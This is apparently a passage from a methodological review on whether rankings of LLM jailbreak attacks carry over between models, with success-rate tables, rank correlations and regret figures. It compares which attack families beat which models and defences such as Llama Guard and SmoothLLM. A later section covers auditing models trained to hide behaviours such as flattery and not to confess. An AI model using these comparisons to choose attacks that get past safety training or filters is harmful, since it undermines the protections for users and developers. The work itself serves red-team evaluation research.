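One objection to reporting all these figures is that a real attacker will use the best setting, so the best ASR is the right measure of the threat. Maple and colleagues agree that researchers should report it, but point out that an attacker can also try several settings. Which figure is useful to a tester depends on how much tuning is possible on the new model. The best score is useful to a tester who can try every setting there, but one who has to fix a setting in advance may do much worse, just as test generators tuned on a few Java classes sometimes did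 worse than the defaults on others.

### When one failure is enough

Much red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, aims to show that a failure can happen, not to measure anything. One harmful response is enough to show this, whatever the budget or the attack's average score, and a person can confirm the harm by reading the response. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and limit their argument to success rates used for comparisons.

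Even a team that only wants examples of failures has to decide which attacks to run. If it could run only two of the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested, it would choose translation and refinement based on the keyword scores, but persuasion and layered fiction based on the rubric scores.

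## Jailbreak attacks ranked on several language models

The ranking of attacks on a single model can change with the judge, attempt budget and settings, so rank transfer is easiest to see in studies that run the same attacks on several models and score them the same way. HarmBench, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues released in early 2024, made such studies easier by giving researchers a shared set of harmful requests and evaluation tools. In five comparisons published between 2024 and 2026, no attack came first on every model, though some ranked near the top on most.

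The attacks in these comparisons fall into a few classes:

- Fixed templates put every request inside the same text, such as one that asks the model to play a character without rules.
- Fiction and nested tasks hide the request inside a story or another harmless-looking job.
- Persuasion gives the model reasons to comply, such as an appeal to authority.
- Translation and ciphers put the request into a less common language or a code.
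- Harmful examples show the model other harmful questions along with answers to them.
- Refinement and tree search use a second language model to revise the request in response to the target's answers.
- Rewriting gets the target model itself to rephrase the request.
- Optimised strings, genetic search and template mutation use an algorithm to look for text that makes the model more likely to comply.
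- Seeded random search adds text to a known jailbreak template and improves the addition by trial and error.
- Guided conversations approach the harmful request over several turns.

### Eight attacks on three small models

Nguyen and colleagues tried each attack on 50 requests. The table gives the percentage of requests on which each attack succeeded, according to their rubric judge.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
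|---|---|---|---|
| Layered fiction | 30 | 32 | 50 |
| Persuasion | 22 | 100 | 36 |
| Optimised string | 18 | 34 | 28 |
| Refinement | 8 | 34 | 20 |
| Translation | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Genetic search | 0 | 64 | 46 |
| Rewriting | 0 | 64 | 4 |
| Harmful examples | 0 | 44 | 2 |
| No attack | 0 | 24 | 0 |

Several attacks tie, so a version of Kendall's tau called tau-b is more suitable here than the simple one. It leaves tied pairs out of the denominator:

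tau-b = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / √(pairs not tied on the first model × pairs not tied on the second)

Three of the 28 pairs of attacks tie on Llama 2, where three attacks scored zero, and two pairs tie on Vicuna. Tau-b for the two models is therefore (9 − 15) / √(25 × 26), or −0.24.

| Models compared | Same order | Opposite orders | Tied on at least one | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
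| Llama 2 and Vicuna | 9 | 15 | 4 | −0.24 |
| Llama 2 and Qwen3 | 19 | 6 | 3 | 0.49 |
| Vicuna and Qwen3 | 15 | 11 | 2 | 0.15 |

Tau-b is the same in both directions, but regret can differ. Using Llama 2's best attack, layered fiction, on Vicuna gives a regret of 68 points, while using Vicuna's best attack, persuasion, on Llama 2 gives a regret of only 8. Regret can't exceed the best attack's score on the model being attacked, which is 30% for Llama 2 and 100% for Vicuna. Between Llama 2 and Qwen3, regret is zero in both directions because layered fiction ranks first on both.

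Nguyen and colleagues published the success rates but not the tau-b and regret figures, which can be calculated from their table. They ran each experiment once, on small models, and gave the attacks different budgets. For example, persuasion had five attempts per request and fiction had one. With five attempts, fiction's success rate on Vicuna was 66%, and using that rate would cut the regret from 68 points to 34.

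### Which reversals are larger than chance

A reversal between two models is convincing only if, on each model, the gap between the two attacks is too large to be chance. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least that large if the attacks were equally good. That probability is below 1% on both models for only four of the 15 reversals between Llama 2 and Vicuna. In those four, layered fiction and the optimised string each beat both genetic search and rewriting on Llama 2 but lose to both on Vicuna.

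The swap between fiction and persuasion at the top of the ranking isn't one of the four. Fiction leads on Llama 2 by 15 requests to 11, which could easily be chance, so persuasion may be just as good there. The interaction is still very large, since persuasion goes from 8 points behind fiction on Llama 2 to 68 points ahead on the other model.

None of the six reversals between Llama 2 and Qwen3 passes the test on both models. Three of them depend on a single Llama 2 response, because translation succeeded on one request there and so ranks above the three attacks that scored zero, all of which did better than translation on Qwen3. If translation had failed on that request, tau-b would be 0.64 instead of 0.49 between Llama 2 and Qwen3, and −0.13 instead of −0.24 between Llama 2 and Vicuna.

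Two of the 11 reversals between Vicuna and Qwen3 pass, and both involve the rewriting attack. Rewriting leads fiction by 32 points on Vicuna and trails it by 46 on Qwen3. The rewriting attack relies on the target model to do the rephrasing, so its success may depend on how well and how willingly each model rephrases, but the researchers didn't test this.

*Evolving Security in LLMs* (Wei, Shang and Bai, 2026) tested four attacks on ten models with 500 samples per attack, so a gap of more than about six points is unlikely to be due to chance. The table shows the percentage success rates on five of the ten models. The attack in the last row combines examples with instructions to ignore the safety rules.

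| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 77 | 1 | 57 | 83 | 71 |
| Template mutation | 16 | 35 | 89 | 39 | 44 |
| Nested tasks | 52 | 61 | 77 | 95 | 52 |
| Override instructions | 12 | 15 | 28 | 30 | 15 |

The cipher attack's success rate is 25 points higher than that of nested tasks on Llama 2 7B, but 60 points lower on Llama 2 70B. Both gaps are far beyond sampling error. A tester who compared the four attacks on the 7B model and then used only the winner on the 70B model would have concluded that the larger model was almost immune to jailbreaks, even though nested tasks succeeded against it 61% of the time.

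Template mutation had the highest success rate on five of the ten models, nested tasks on three and the cipher on two. Wei and colleagues write that nested tasks had the highest success rate on most models, but their own figures don't support this. Nested tasks did come first or second on nine models, and missed second place by one point on the other. They were never more than 25 points behind the best attack on any model, whereas template mutation was up to 61 points behind, despite coming first more often. The bottom of the ranking was also stable, with override instructions last on nine models.

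### An attack that came first on most models

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence that one attack can work best across models, in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, also known as JailbreakRadar. They ran 17 attacks on eight models with 160 requests. Five of the attacks needed access to a model's internals, so only 12 ran on all eight. GPT-4 judged the responses, and its verdicts matched human labels on about 95% of a sample of 640. The table shows the success rates of five of the attacks, in percent.

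| Attack | Vicuna | ChatGLM3 | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded random search | 100 | 93 | 88 | 88 | 55 | 100 | 74 | 85 |
| Tree search | 74 | 76 | 44 | 47 | 43 | 81 | 71 | 74 |
| Refinement | 76 | 54 | 48 | 46 | 41 | 62 | 80 | 78 |
| Role-play template | 99 | 93 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 62 | 88 |
| Translation into Zulu | 18 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 21 | 79 | 76 | 1 |
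| No attack | 52 | 38 | 31 | 39 | 39 | 44 | 38 | 47 |

Seeded random search came first or tied for first on six of the eight models. It trailed the role-play template by three points on PaLM 2 and refinement by six points on GPT-4. Neither gap is clearly larger than chance could produce with 160 requests, so the results are compatible with seeded random search being the best or joint best attack on all eight models.

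The role-play template would have been a much worse choice. It scored highest on PaLM 2, but a tester who then used it on Llama 3 would have had a regret of 88 points. It did worse on Llama 3 than no attack, which suggests that the template made the model refuse requests it would otherwise have answered.

The scores without an attack are high because some of the 160 requests, which Chouldechova and colleagues later reran, are barely harmful. Without an attack, the models answered 86% of the requests about political activities, compared with 6% of those about hate and harassment. Easy requests bring scores closer together, so they can't explain a 40-point lead on Llama 3.

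Seeded random search ranked consistently across models, but its prompts were much less effective when reused on a different model. When Chu and colleagues reused its Vicuna prompts on Llama 2, the success rate was 21%, compared with 88% when the search ran on Llama 2 itself. Reused prompts from genetic search did better, at 39%. A tester who can't rerun the search on a new model may therefore need a different attack from one who can.

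Seeded random search was much less reliable in a later comparison. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, introduced an evaluation framework called Security Cube and used HarmBench requests to test 13 attacks on ten models. The same attack again came first or tied for first on six of them, with success rates of 91% to 99%. On the other four models it almost never worked:

| Model | Seeded random search | Best attack | Regret |
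|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0% | Guided conversation, 73% | 73 points |
| o1-mini | 0% | Nested tasks, 68.5% | 68.5 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | Nested tasks, 79.5% | 74.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | Template mutation, 64% | 64 points |

These gaps are far too large to be due to chance. Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores to better safety training in recent models, including training models to reason about safety rules before they answer. Better safety training can't be the whole explanation, because the attack still succeeded on 95% of requests on Qwen3-235B, which is as recent as most of the four. It also doesn't explain why nested tasks worked better on Claude 3.7 Sonnet than on the older Llama 3 8B.

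The answer to which attack is best overall depends on the measure:

| Attack | Models where it came first or tied | Average success rate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded random search | 6 | 57.7% | 74.5 points |
| Nested tasks | 3 | 66.6% | 73 points |
| Guided conversation | 1 | 61.4% | 44 points |

Nested tasks had the best average but never worked on Qwen2.5-Max. Guided conversation ranked first on only one model but had the smallest worst-case regret of all 13 attacks.

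The full rankings agree closely for some pairs of models and not at all for others. Tau is 0.67 between GPT-3.5 and the small Qwen2.5 model, but −0.08 between GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On o1-mini, six of the 13 attacks scored between 0% and 3.5%, and their order is mostly noise. A low tau with o1-mini would therefore be weak evidence of an interaction, but the changes at the top of its ranking are stronger evidence.

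Running each attack only once per request may also give a misleading measure of how well some attacks work. Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts for each of twelve questions and measured how much the outcomes varied. The standard deviation averaged 0.44 for nested tasks, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a success-or-failure outcome, and 0.03 for seeded random search. Nested tasks often succeeded with one prompt and failed with another on the same question, so they would probably gain more from extra attempts than seeded random search would.

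### Models from the same developer

Testers of a new model often have results from an earlier version of it. In the data from Chu and colleagues, the earlier version's ranking of attacks would have predicted the newer version's very well for one pair of models and badly for another. On the twelve attacks that ran on every model, tau-b is 0.93 between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but only 0.05 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The success rate of one fixed template fell from 73% on GPT-3.5 to 8% on GPT-4, while that of an attack combining encoding with instructions about the form of the answer rose from 31% to 74%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's greater ability to read encoded text also made it more vulnerable to such attacks.

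The same attack can rank first on two models even when the rest of the order differs. Seeded random search ranks first of twelve attacks on both Vicuna and Llama 3, although tau-b between the two rankings is −0.11.

The ranking of individual templates can also change between model generations. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *PIG*, tested whether jailbreaks could make a model reveal private details, such as a bank account number, that they placed in its standing instructions. One of the attacks was a collection of 29 templates and encodings. On Llama 2, the most successful templates were one that dictates a writing style and one that sets up a pretend developer mode. On Llama 3, one that discourages refusals worked better. With this many candidates, a change in the top template is weak evidence of an important difference between the generations, as Chang and colleagues showed with 91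 templates.

The collection as a whole was more stable than its members. It had the highest success rate of the eleven existing attacks on both Llama models, with 85% on Llama 2 and 100% on Llama 3, but it had 29 tries at each request, so this isn't a fair comparison with attacks that had fewer. On Claude 3.5, Wang and colleagues found that the collection succeeded on 40% of requests, while an attack that hides the request in code succeeded on 83%.

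The evidence on more recent models is thinner. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco ran only two of the four attack families, tree search and persuasion, on all three models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1). Tree search ranked above persuasion on all three. Franco tested fixed disguises on every request and refinement on only some requests for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and tested neither on Fable 5.1. Franco writes that the strongest attack is not the same for every target, but in the published totals it is tree search on all three.

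Tree search's lead over refinement is less certain than those totals suggest, because the two attack families weren't tried on the same requests. In three harm categories (social harms, privacy and cybersecurity), both were tried on nearly all the requests on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Refinement had more successes there, by 220 to 186 on Opus 4.8 and 105 to 91 on Fable 5. Either gap could be due to chance, so it is unclear which family ranks higher.

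The ranking clearly reversed in only one harm category, crime and economic harm. Tree search beat persuasion there by 11.5% to 4.9% on Opus 4.8, but persuasion won by 15.7% to 11.3% on Fable 5.1. The category has about 1,000 requests, so chance would rarely produce either gap, although searching ten categories makes a reversal easier to find. The attack set-up also changed. Franco used a newer attacking model on Fable 5.1 and had it steer the tree search too, whereas a separate model did the steering in the earlier tests. If the newer model was worse at steering, tree search would have done worse relative to persuasion for a reason unrelated to Fable 5.1.

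### What defences do to the order

Developers often add defences around a model, such as a filter that checks requests or responses. The defended model counts as a different system under test. Wei and colleagues repeated their four attacks with three defences. Goal prioritisation adds an instruction to put safety first, Llama Guard is a classifier that flags harmful text, and SmoothLLM alters the request before the model sees it. The table shows percentage success rates on Llama 3.1 8B.

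| Attack | No defence | Goal prioritisation | Llama Guard | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template mutation | 89 | 35 | 17 | 63 |
| Nested tasks | 77 | 29 | 21 | 53 |
| Cipher | 57 | 1 | 35 | 2 |
| Override instructions | 28 | 14 | 11 | 28 |

The cipher attack moved from third to first with Llama Guard and to last with the other two defences. Across the ten models, it came first on five with Llama Guard and last on all ten with either of the other defences. Wei and colleagues think a classifier that doesn't decode the text may fail to recognise the request, whereas altering the text can make the code unreadable. Template mutation came first on five undefended models but on none with Llama Guard.

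Xu and colleagues report how much each defence reduced each attack's success rate on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Multiplying their reductions by the original rates gives approximate scores for the defended models:

| Attack | Mistral | Mistral with Llama Guard | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded random search | 91% | 1% | 97% | 0% |
| Guided conversation | 76% | 60% | 68% | 33% |
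| Nested tasks | 91% | 37% | 66% | 48% |
| Refinement | 80% | 60% | 37% | 37% |

Seeded random search ranks first or ties for first on both undefended models but is nearly useless on both defended ones. Chu and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested eight defences. No defence stopped every attack, but even lightweight ones completely stopped the group that includes seeded random search, genetic search and template mutation. These attacks start from existing jailbreak texts, so their prompts resemble each other and are easy to detect.

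A strong defence can also make the rankings on two models more alike. Another defence in the study by Xu and colleagues checks a model's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak. With this defence, guided conversation ranked first and translation second on both Mistral and Llama 3. Without it, translation ranked tenth of 13 on Mistral and fifth on Llama 3. None of the other eleven attacks succeeded more than about 3% of the time against the defence, and almost all scored near zero, so their order is close to meaningless.

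## What predicts whether a ranking carries over

Comparisons of a few models can't show what predicts whether a ranking of attacks will carry over from one model to another, because the models differ in several ways at once. Nguyen and colleagues note that their three models differ in design, training and settings, which their experiments did not vary one at a time. Larger studies give some evidence about possible predictors, such as a shared model family or similar safety training. Most of these studies test whether attacks that work well on one model also work well on another, which is a weaker claim than that the whole ranking carries over.

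### Shared model family

In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla and colleagues ran 70 attacks on 15 open-weight models. A learning program tried attacks on one model and became more likely to choose those that succeeded. The researchers then froze its probabilities of choosing each attack and used them to pick attacks for 1,239 new requests on another model. The table shows the results on Google's Gemma 3 27B.

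| Model on which the program learned | Success on Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B itself | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | about 82% |

Learning on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model did only two points worse than learning on the target itself. By comparison, the same learning method beat a random choice of attacks by about 27 points on average across the 15 models. But preferences from a Llama model, which has a different developer, did slightly better, so the result doesn't show that transfer depends on a shared model family. Preferences from larger proxy models worked better, but three proxies are too few to establish a pattern.

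The attacks that usually worked best did poorly on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. One attack had an average success rate of about 73% across the models but only 6% on gpt-oss-20b, while the program reached 49% there using preferences learned on that model. That 49% is a weighted average over the attacks the program chose, so at least one of them must have done about that well, and using the 6% attack instead would have meant a regret of at least 43 points. The best attacks on gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b were different from those on the other models, which could be because the two belong to the same family or because of OpenAI's safety training.

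Attacks chosen using preferences learned on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 21% of requests against Grok, a closed model from xAI. This figure alone doesn't show how much learning on Llama rather than Grok lowered the success rate, because even the best of the 70 attacks might do badly on Grok. Shukla and colleagues also found that results varied considerably with Grok's settings and the time of day.

In Chang and colleagues' experiment on small models, the chance that a reliable jailbreak carried over to another model fell most when the two models came from different pretraining runs. Also changing the training text lowered that chance by only a further 0.022.

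Models of different sizes, such as Gemma 12B and 27B, necessarily come from different pretraining runs. If the result for small models also holds for large ones, a shared developer and shared data may therefore be little evidence that a ranking will carry over. Testers have better reason to reuse an old ranking when an update starts from the same pretrained model. However, commercial developers' data may differ more than the 25 collections in this experiment did.

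### Why a high score does not prove that the order transferred

The 87% on Gemma 27B shows that attacks favoured on the 12B model also work on the larger one, but it is very weak evidence about the order of the other attacks. Seventy attacks form 2,415 pairs, and any one attack appears in only 69 of them. If the program always used a single attack that was the best on both models, its regret would be zero even if the other 2,346 pairs had opposite orders on the two models, which would give a tau of −0.94.

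The score also doesn't prove that the same attack is best on both models. Sixteen of the 70 attacks averaged at least 60%, so several may be almost equally good on an easy target, and a program that favoured any of them would score well. Shukla and colleagues used the same judge, Gemma 3 27B, for all 15 models, so its errors could also make transfer look better than it is.

This matters to a tester who wants to drop weak attacks, but not much to one who needs only one strong attack. When the researchers removed the 60 attacks with the highest averages, several learning methods still succeeded on about half of the requests using the remaining ten, compared with about 20% for choosing among those ten at random. An attack near the bottom of the average ranking can therefore still be useful on a particular model.

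### Similar safety training

Some of the best evidence that training affects which method performs best comes from a related task, finding hidden behaviours in a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools for this task on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Every version started from the same model, so differences between model families can't explain the results.

The researchers trained one of 14 behaviours into each version, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. Half the versions learned the behaviour from fictional documents describing it, and half from conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using one of two methods. The weaker method taught the model to imitate evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

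An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each tool. A run succeeded if one of the agent's ten guesses described the hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many text openings, which the target then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

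This tool's advantage depended heavily on how the target had learned its behaviour. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained versions with the weaker training against confession, compared with 40.2% for chat alone, and in 82.6% on those with the stronger training. But on conversation-trained versions with the stronger training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

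Sheshadri and colleagues note that continuing text matches the format in which the document-trained versions learned their behaviour. A tester who had compared tools only on those versions would reasonably but wrongly have expected it to have a large advantage elsewhere.

On document-trained versions with the weaker training against confession, the five tools that read or change a model's internal activity beat chat alone by an average of 6.7 points. With the stronger training, they trailed it by 3.5 points.

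The researchers tuned the tools on 12 of the 56 versions, all with the weaker training, so part of this reversal may come from fitting the tools too closely to those versions. This doesn't explain why text completion remained effective on document-trained versions after the stronger training. The 12 also included both document-trained and conversation-trained versions, so the researchers had not tuned the tools only for documents.

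### The capability gap between attacker and target

When a language model writes attack prompts, its capability may affect how well they work. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They used four techniques (refinement, tree search, persuasion and guided conversation) and measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics.

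For each pair, they took the highest ASR that any technique reached, usually with 25 attempts per request. They then fitted this relationship separately for each target:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

Here logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), which converts a percentage to a scale with no upper or lower limit. Across most of the targets, the median values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With these values, an attacker that scores 62% on the exam should succeed on about 68% of requests against a target that scores 40%. If the two models swap roles, the predicted success rate falls to about 9%.

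If k is the same for every target, the formula has an attacker term and a target term on the logit scale, with no interaction between them. On any given target, a more capable attacker has a larger gap and therefore a higher predicted ASR. If the formula held exactly, the ranking of attacker models would be the same on every target, even if k differed between targets, as long as k was always positive.

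Real results only approximate the formula. The rank correlation between an attacker's exam score and its average success across targets was above 0.84. That is strong, but it doesn't show that the attackers ranked in the same order on each target.

The ranking of techniques seems less stable across targets than the ranking of attacker models. Tree search was the most effective technique overall and persuasion the least, but persuasion did better against well-protected targets. The evidence for this reversal is limited because Panfilov and colleagues tested persuasion and guided conversation on only some of the attacker-target pairs. They also fitted the formula to only the best technique's result for each pair, so it can't predict which technique will work best. Calculating tau between targets separately for attacker models and techniques would directly test whether the attacker ranking is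 more stable.

A technique's rank can also depend on which model carries it out. Guided conversation did worse here than refinement and tree search, and Panfilov and colleagues attribute its original success to using GPT-4 as the attacker. If two studies rank such techniques differently, the cause may be the attacker model rather than the target.

Safety training can outweigh the capability gap. The three sizes of Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B were much harder to break than their exam scores would suggest. Later Llama models returned to the general trend, so a tester who expected the same robustness from the whole family would have been wrong.

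Other work predicts a model's overall robustness without an exam score. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) estimates a new model's ASR from its responses to between one and 100 prompts, together with results from 50 other models. This helps decide which model most needs better defences, but it estimates only the system effect, so it can't rank the attacks.

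### Subject domain

A ranking may also need to hold when requests to the same model cover a different subject. Shukla and colleagues sorted their requests into finance, healthcare, education, cybersecurity, law and public harm. For each domain, they learned preferences from the other five and tested them on the one left out. Average success changed by at most about six points compared with learning on all six, whichever learning method they used.

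This suggests that strong attacks on these models mostly stay strong when the subject changes. However, the figures are averages over 15 models, so changes on individual models could be larger. They also have the same limitation as the results on proxy models, because a learning program can succeed without information about the order of the weaker attacks.

Domain appears to matter more on some commercial models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built attacks from 67 components, including role-play framings, encodings and false claims of authority. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. The requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

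Because the random combinations included each component independently of the others, the researchers could estimate how much each one helped. They defined a component's lift as the success rate of combinations with it minus the success rate of combinations without it. Of the six components they broke down by model and domain, three raised success consistently across both, and the other three had mixed effects.

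The six components are examples, so they don't show what share of all 67 would transfer. The breakdown also covers only Grok and Gemini models, on which the researchers had found attacks that succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain. They found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A component that works broadly on the less resistant models may therefore not help on the more resistant ones.

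A model update can reduce the number of successful combinations in just one domain. Of the combinations the tester chose, ten worked reliably for biology on Grok 4.3, but none did on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many successful combinations as Grok 4.3.

The weak spots were easier to predict than the effects of some components. Timm and colleagues ranked ten pairings of model and domain by how often the random combinations succeeded, and again by how often the chosen ones did. The rank correlation was 0.93. Because these rankings compare systems rather than attacks, a tester can use them to decide where to look for failures but not which component to use.

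Domain may have had little effect in the study by Shukla and colleagues because they tested open-weight models, which run without a provider's filters. A commercial provider can add protection against particular dangers, such as biological weapons. Neither study isolates the effect of such filters.

In *AuditBench*, the better tool also depended on which behaviour the researchers had hidden. One tool gave the agent summaries of an automated auditor's conversations with the target. With this tool, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. The conversations were mostly about high-stakes sabotage, and the agent tended to rely on the summaries instead of exploring for itself.

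### How closely a method fits its first target

A method may score higher on the model it was developed on because it is fitted to that model. This gain is part of the interaction between method and model, so it can disappear on the next model. Closely fitted methods should then fall in the ranking relative to general ones, unless the tester can refit them. For example, Chu and colleagues found that seeded random search did far better on Llama 2 when they ran it afresh than when they reused its Vicuna prompts.

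Attacker models can have the same problem. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained to jailbreak one target often did badly against newer targets. Such an attacker might rank first on its original target but well below a general-purpose model on a newer one.

Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to do badly because providers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they wrote a new version of each technique that kept its underlying idea. They also left out methods that search for a prompt by repeatedly querying the target. Their results therefore show how well general ideas transfer, but don't show how well closely fitted attacks would.

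An attack that works best on one set of requests can also fail on new requests to the same model. Shukla and colleagues tested a simple procedure that tries all 70 attacks on a small sample of about 130 requests and keeps the winner. On Llama 3.1 70B, the procedure chose an encoding attack that succeeded on only 5.1% of new requests. A learning program that went through the requests in the same order, but used all of them, reached 67.2%. The researchers deliberately looked for a sample that would mislead the procedure, so the example shows that this failure can happen but not how often it would with a random sample.

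### Similar internal representations

Two models may share weaknesses because they process text in similar ways. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested this idea on 20 open-weight models. The study applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and collected ten responses to each resulting prompt from every model.

To measure similarity, they gave the models 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the internal activity each prompt produced. For every prompt, they found the 100 others with the most similar activity in the same model. Two models count as similar if many of these closest prompts are the same in both. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure doesn't depend directly on how the models refuse dangerous requests.

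The researchers then measured how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another. They used the AUROC, which compares a random prompt that succeeds on the second model with a random one that fails there. It is the chance that the successful prompt had the higher score on the first model, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

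Attacks never transferred poorly between highly similar models, so high similarity is a reason to expect transfer. They sometimes transferred well between dissimilar models too, so low similarity isn't a reason to expect them to fail. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues also trained three models to imitate the harmless answers of a model from another family. This made each pair more similar and increased attack transfer from the imitator to the original. The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the training also included refusals of harmful requests, so the prompts that still broke the imitator may have been stronger attacks in general. Training on the refusals alone would help separate the two explanations.

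The AUROC compares the order of prompts on two models, so it is close to a measure of rank transfer. But each prompt combines a technique with a request. The AUROC could be high because questions about one subject are easier than questions about another on both models, even if the best technique differs between them. The results make it plausible, but don't establish, that techniques rank similarly on similar models.

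A direct test would average each technique's scores over all requests, rank the 33 techniques on every model and check whether similar models have similar rankings. It should also allow for noise, which makes rankings look less alike than they are. Chang and colleagues use a correction for this with their 91 templates:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of ranking 1 × reliability of ranking 2)

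Researchers estimate a ranking's reliability by splitting a model's responses into two halves, ranking the templates on each half and calculating the correlation r between the two rankings. The reliability of the full ranking is 2r / (1 + r), because the full set has twice as much data as each half. If r is 0.6 for both models, each ranking has a reliability of 0.75, and correcting for unreliability raises an observed correlation of 0.6 between the models to 0.8. Researchers could run this test on the 190 pairs formed by the 20 models in the study by Angell and colleagues.

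## How many systems a comparison needs to cover

Most comparisons of jailbreak attacks cover fewer than twenty models, and many cover between three and ten. Readers then apply the results to models outside the study. To justify this, they have to treat the tested models as a sample from a larger population, such as all the chat models a lab might want to test. An attack that beats the others on every model in a small sample could still lose on many models in that population.

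### What a clean sweep proves

Suppose method A beats method B on all k systems in a study, and the researchers drew those systems independently from the population. Let p be the share of the population on which A would come out ahead in the same test. The chance of a clean sweep is then p^k. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value at which that chance is exactly 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/k)

| Systems tested, all won by A | Lower bound on the share A wins |
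|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

With four systems the bound is 47%, so five is the smallest number for which winning on every system shows that A wins on most of the population. With ten systems, a single loss lowers the bound from 74% to 61%.

The same arithmetic applies to tests that find no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that if a model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, a tester needs 299 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no harm below 5%. Likewise, A would have to win on all 299 systems tested to show with 95% confidence that it wins on at least 99% of systems. Hardly anyone can test that many models, although collecting 299 prompts is easy.

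Testing more prompts on the same models does not improve the bound, because k stays the same. It does make it clearer whether A really beats B on those models. In their advice on testing software, Arcuri and Briand recommend at least 1,000 runs of each randomised algorithm on every program, and separately say that generalisable results need a large number of programs.

Franco found that tree search beat persuasion on three Anthropic models, which gives a lower bound of only 37% even if we treat models from the same company as independent. ITS4SDC, which selects simulated drives, beat random selection on all 36 collections. That would give a lower bound of 92% if the collections were independent, but some were probably too similar for that.

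The bound also assumes that the tester chose A and B before seeing the results. Eight methods form 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good and their order were random on each of five systems, any given pair would have a one-in-16 chance of one method beating the other on all five. On average, 1.75 of the 28 pairs would show this result.

### Comparing a study with an imagined repeat

Counting wins only answers a question about one pair of methods. Matteucci and Neumann developed a measure called kernel external validity, which works for whole rankings. It is the probability that two studies of the same size would give similar results. It works as follows:

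1. Divide the conditions of the experiment into fixed and random factors. In a comparison of attacks, the judge, the attempt budget and the list of requests might be fixed. The model is a random factor if the conclusion is meant to hold for other models.
2. Draw n systems at random and rank all the methods on each one.
3. Choose a kernel, a function that scores how similar two rankings are. The choice depends on what the tester wants to know.
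4. Imagine a second study with another n systems drawn in the same way, and measure the distance between the two collections of rankings.
5. Estimate the probability that this distance is at most a chosen tolerance, ε. The study is valid at level α if the probability is at least α.

Each of the three questions that Matteucci and Neumann separate has its own kernel:

| Question | Kernel | What it compares |
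|---|---|---|
| Does one method keep its rank? | Borda | How many methods rank level with it or below it |
| Do the top methods stay the same? | Jaccard | Methods in both top groups, as a share of those in either |
| Does the whole order hold? | Mallows | How many pairs of methods are in a different order |

The Mallows kernel for two rankings r₁ and r₂ is:

k(r₁, r₂) = e^(−ν × d)

Here d is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently, and a pair tied in only one ranking counts as half. The constant ν sets how quickly similarity falls as d grows. Matteucci and Neumann set it to 1 divided by the total number of pairs, so similarity ranges from 1 for identical rankings to e^(−1), or 0.37, for reversed ones. In the invented table at the start, the rankings for systems 1 and 3 differ on two of the three pairs, so their similarity is e^(−2/3), or 0.51.

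The distance between two studies is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within study 1 + average similarity within study 2 − 2 × average similarity between the studies

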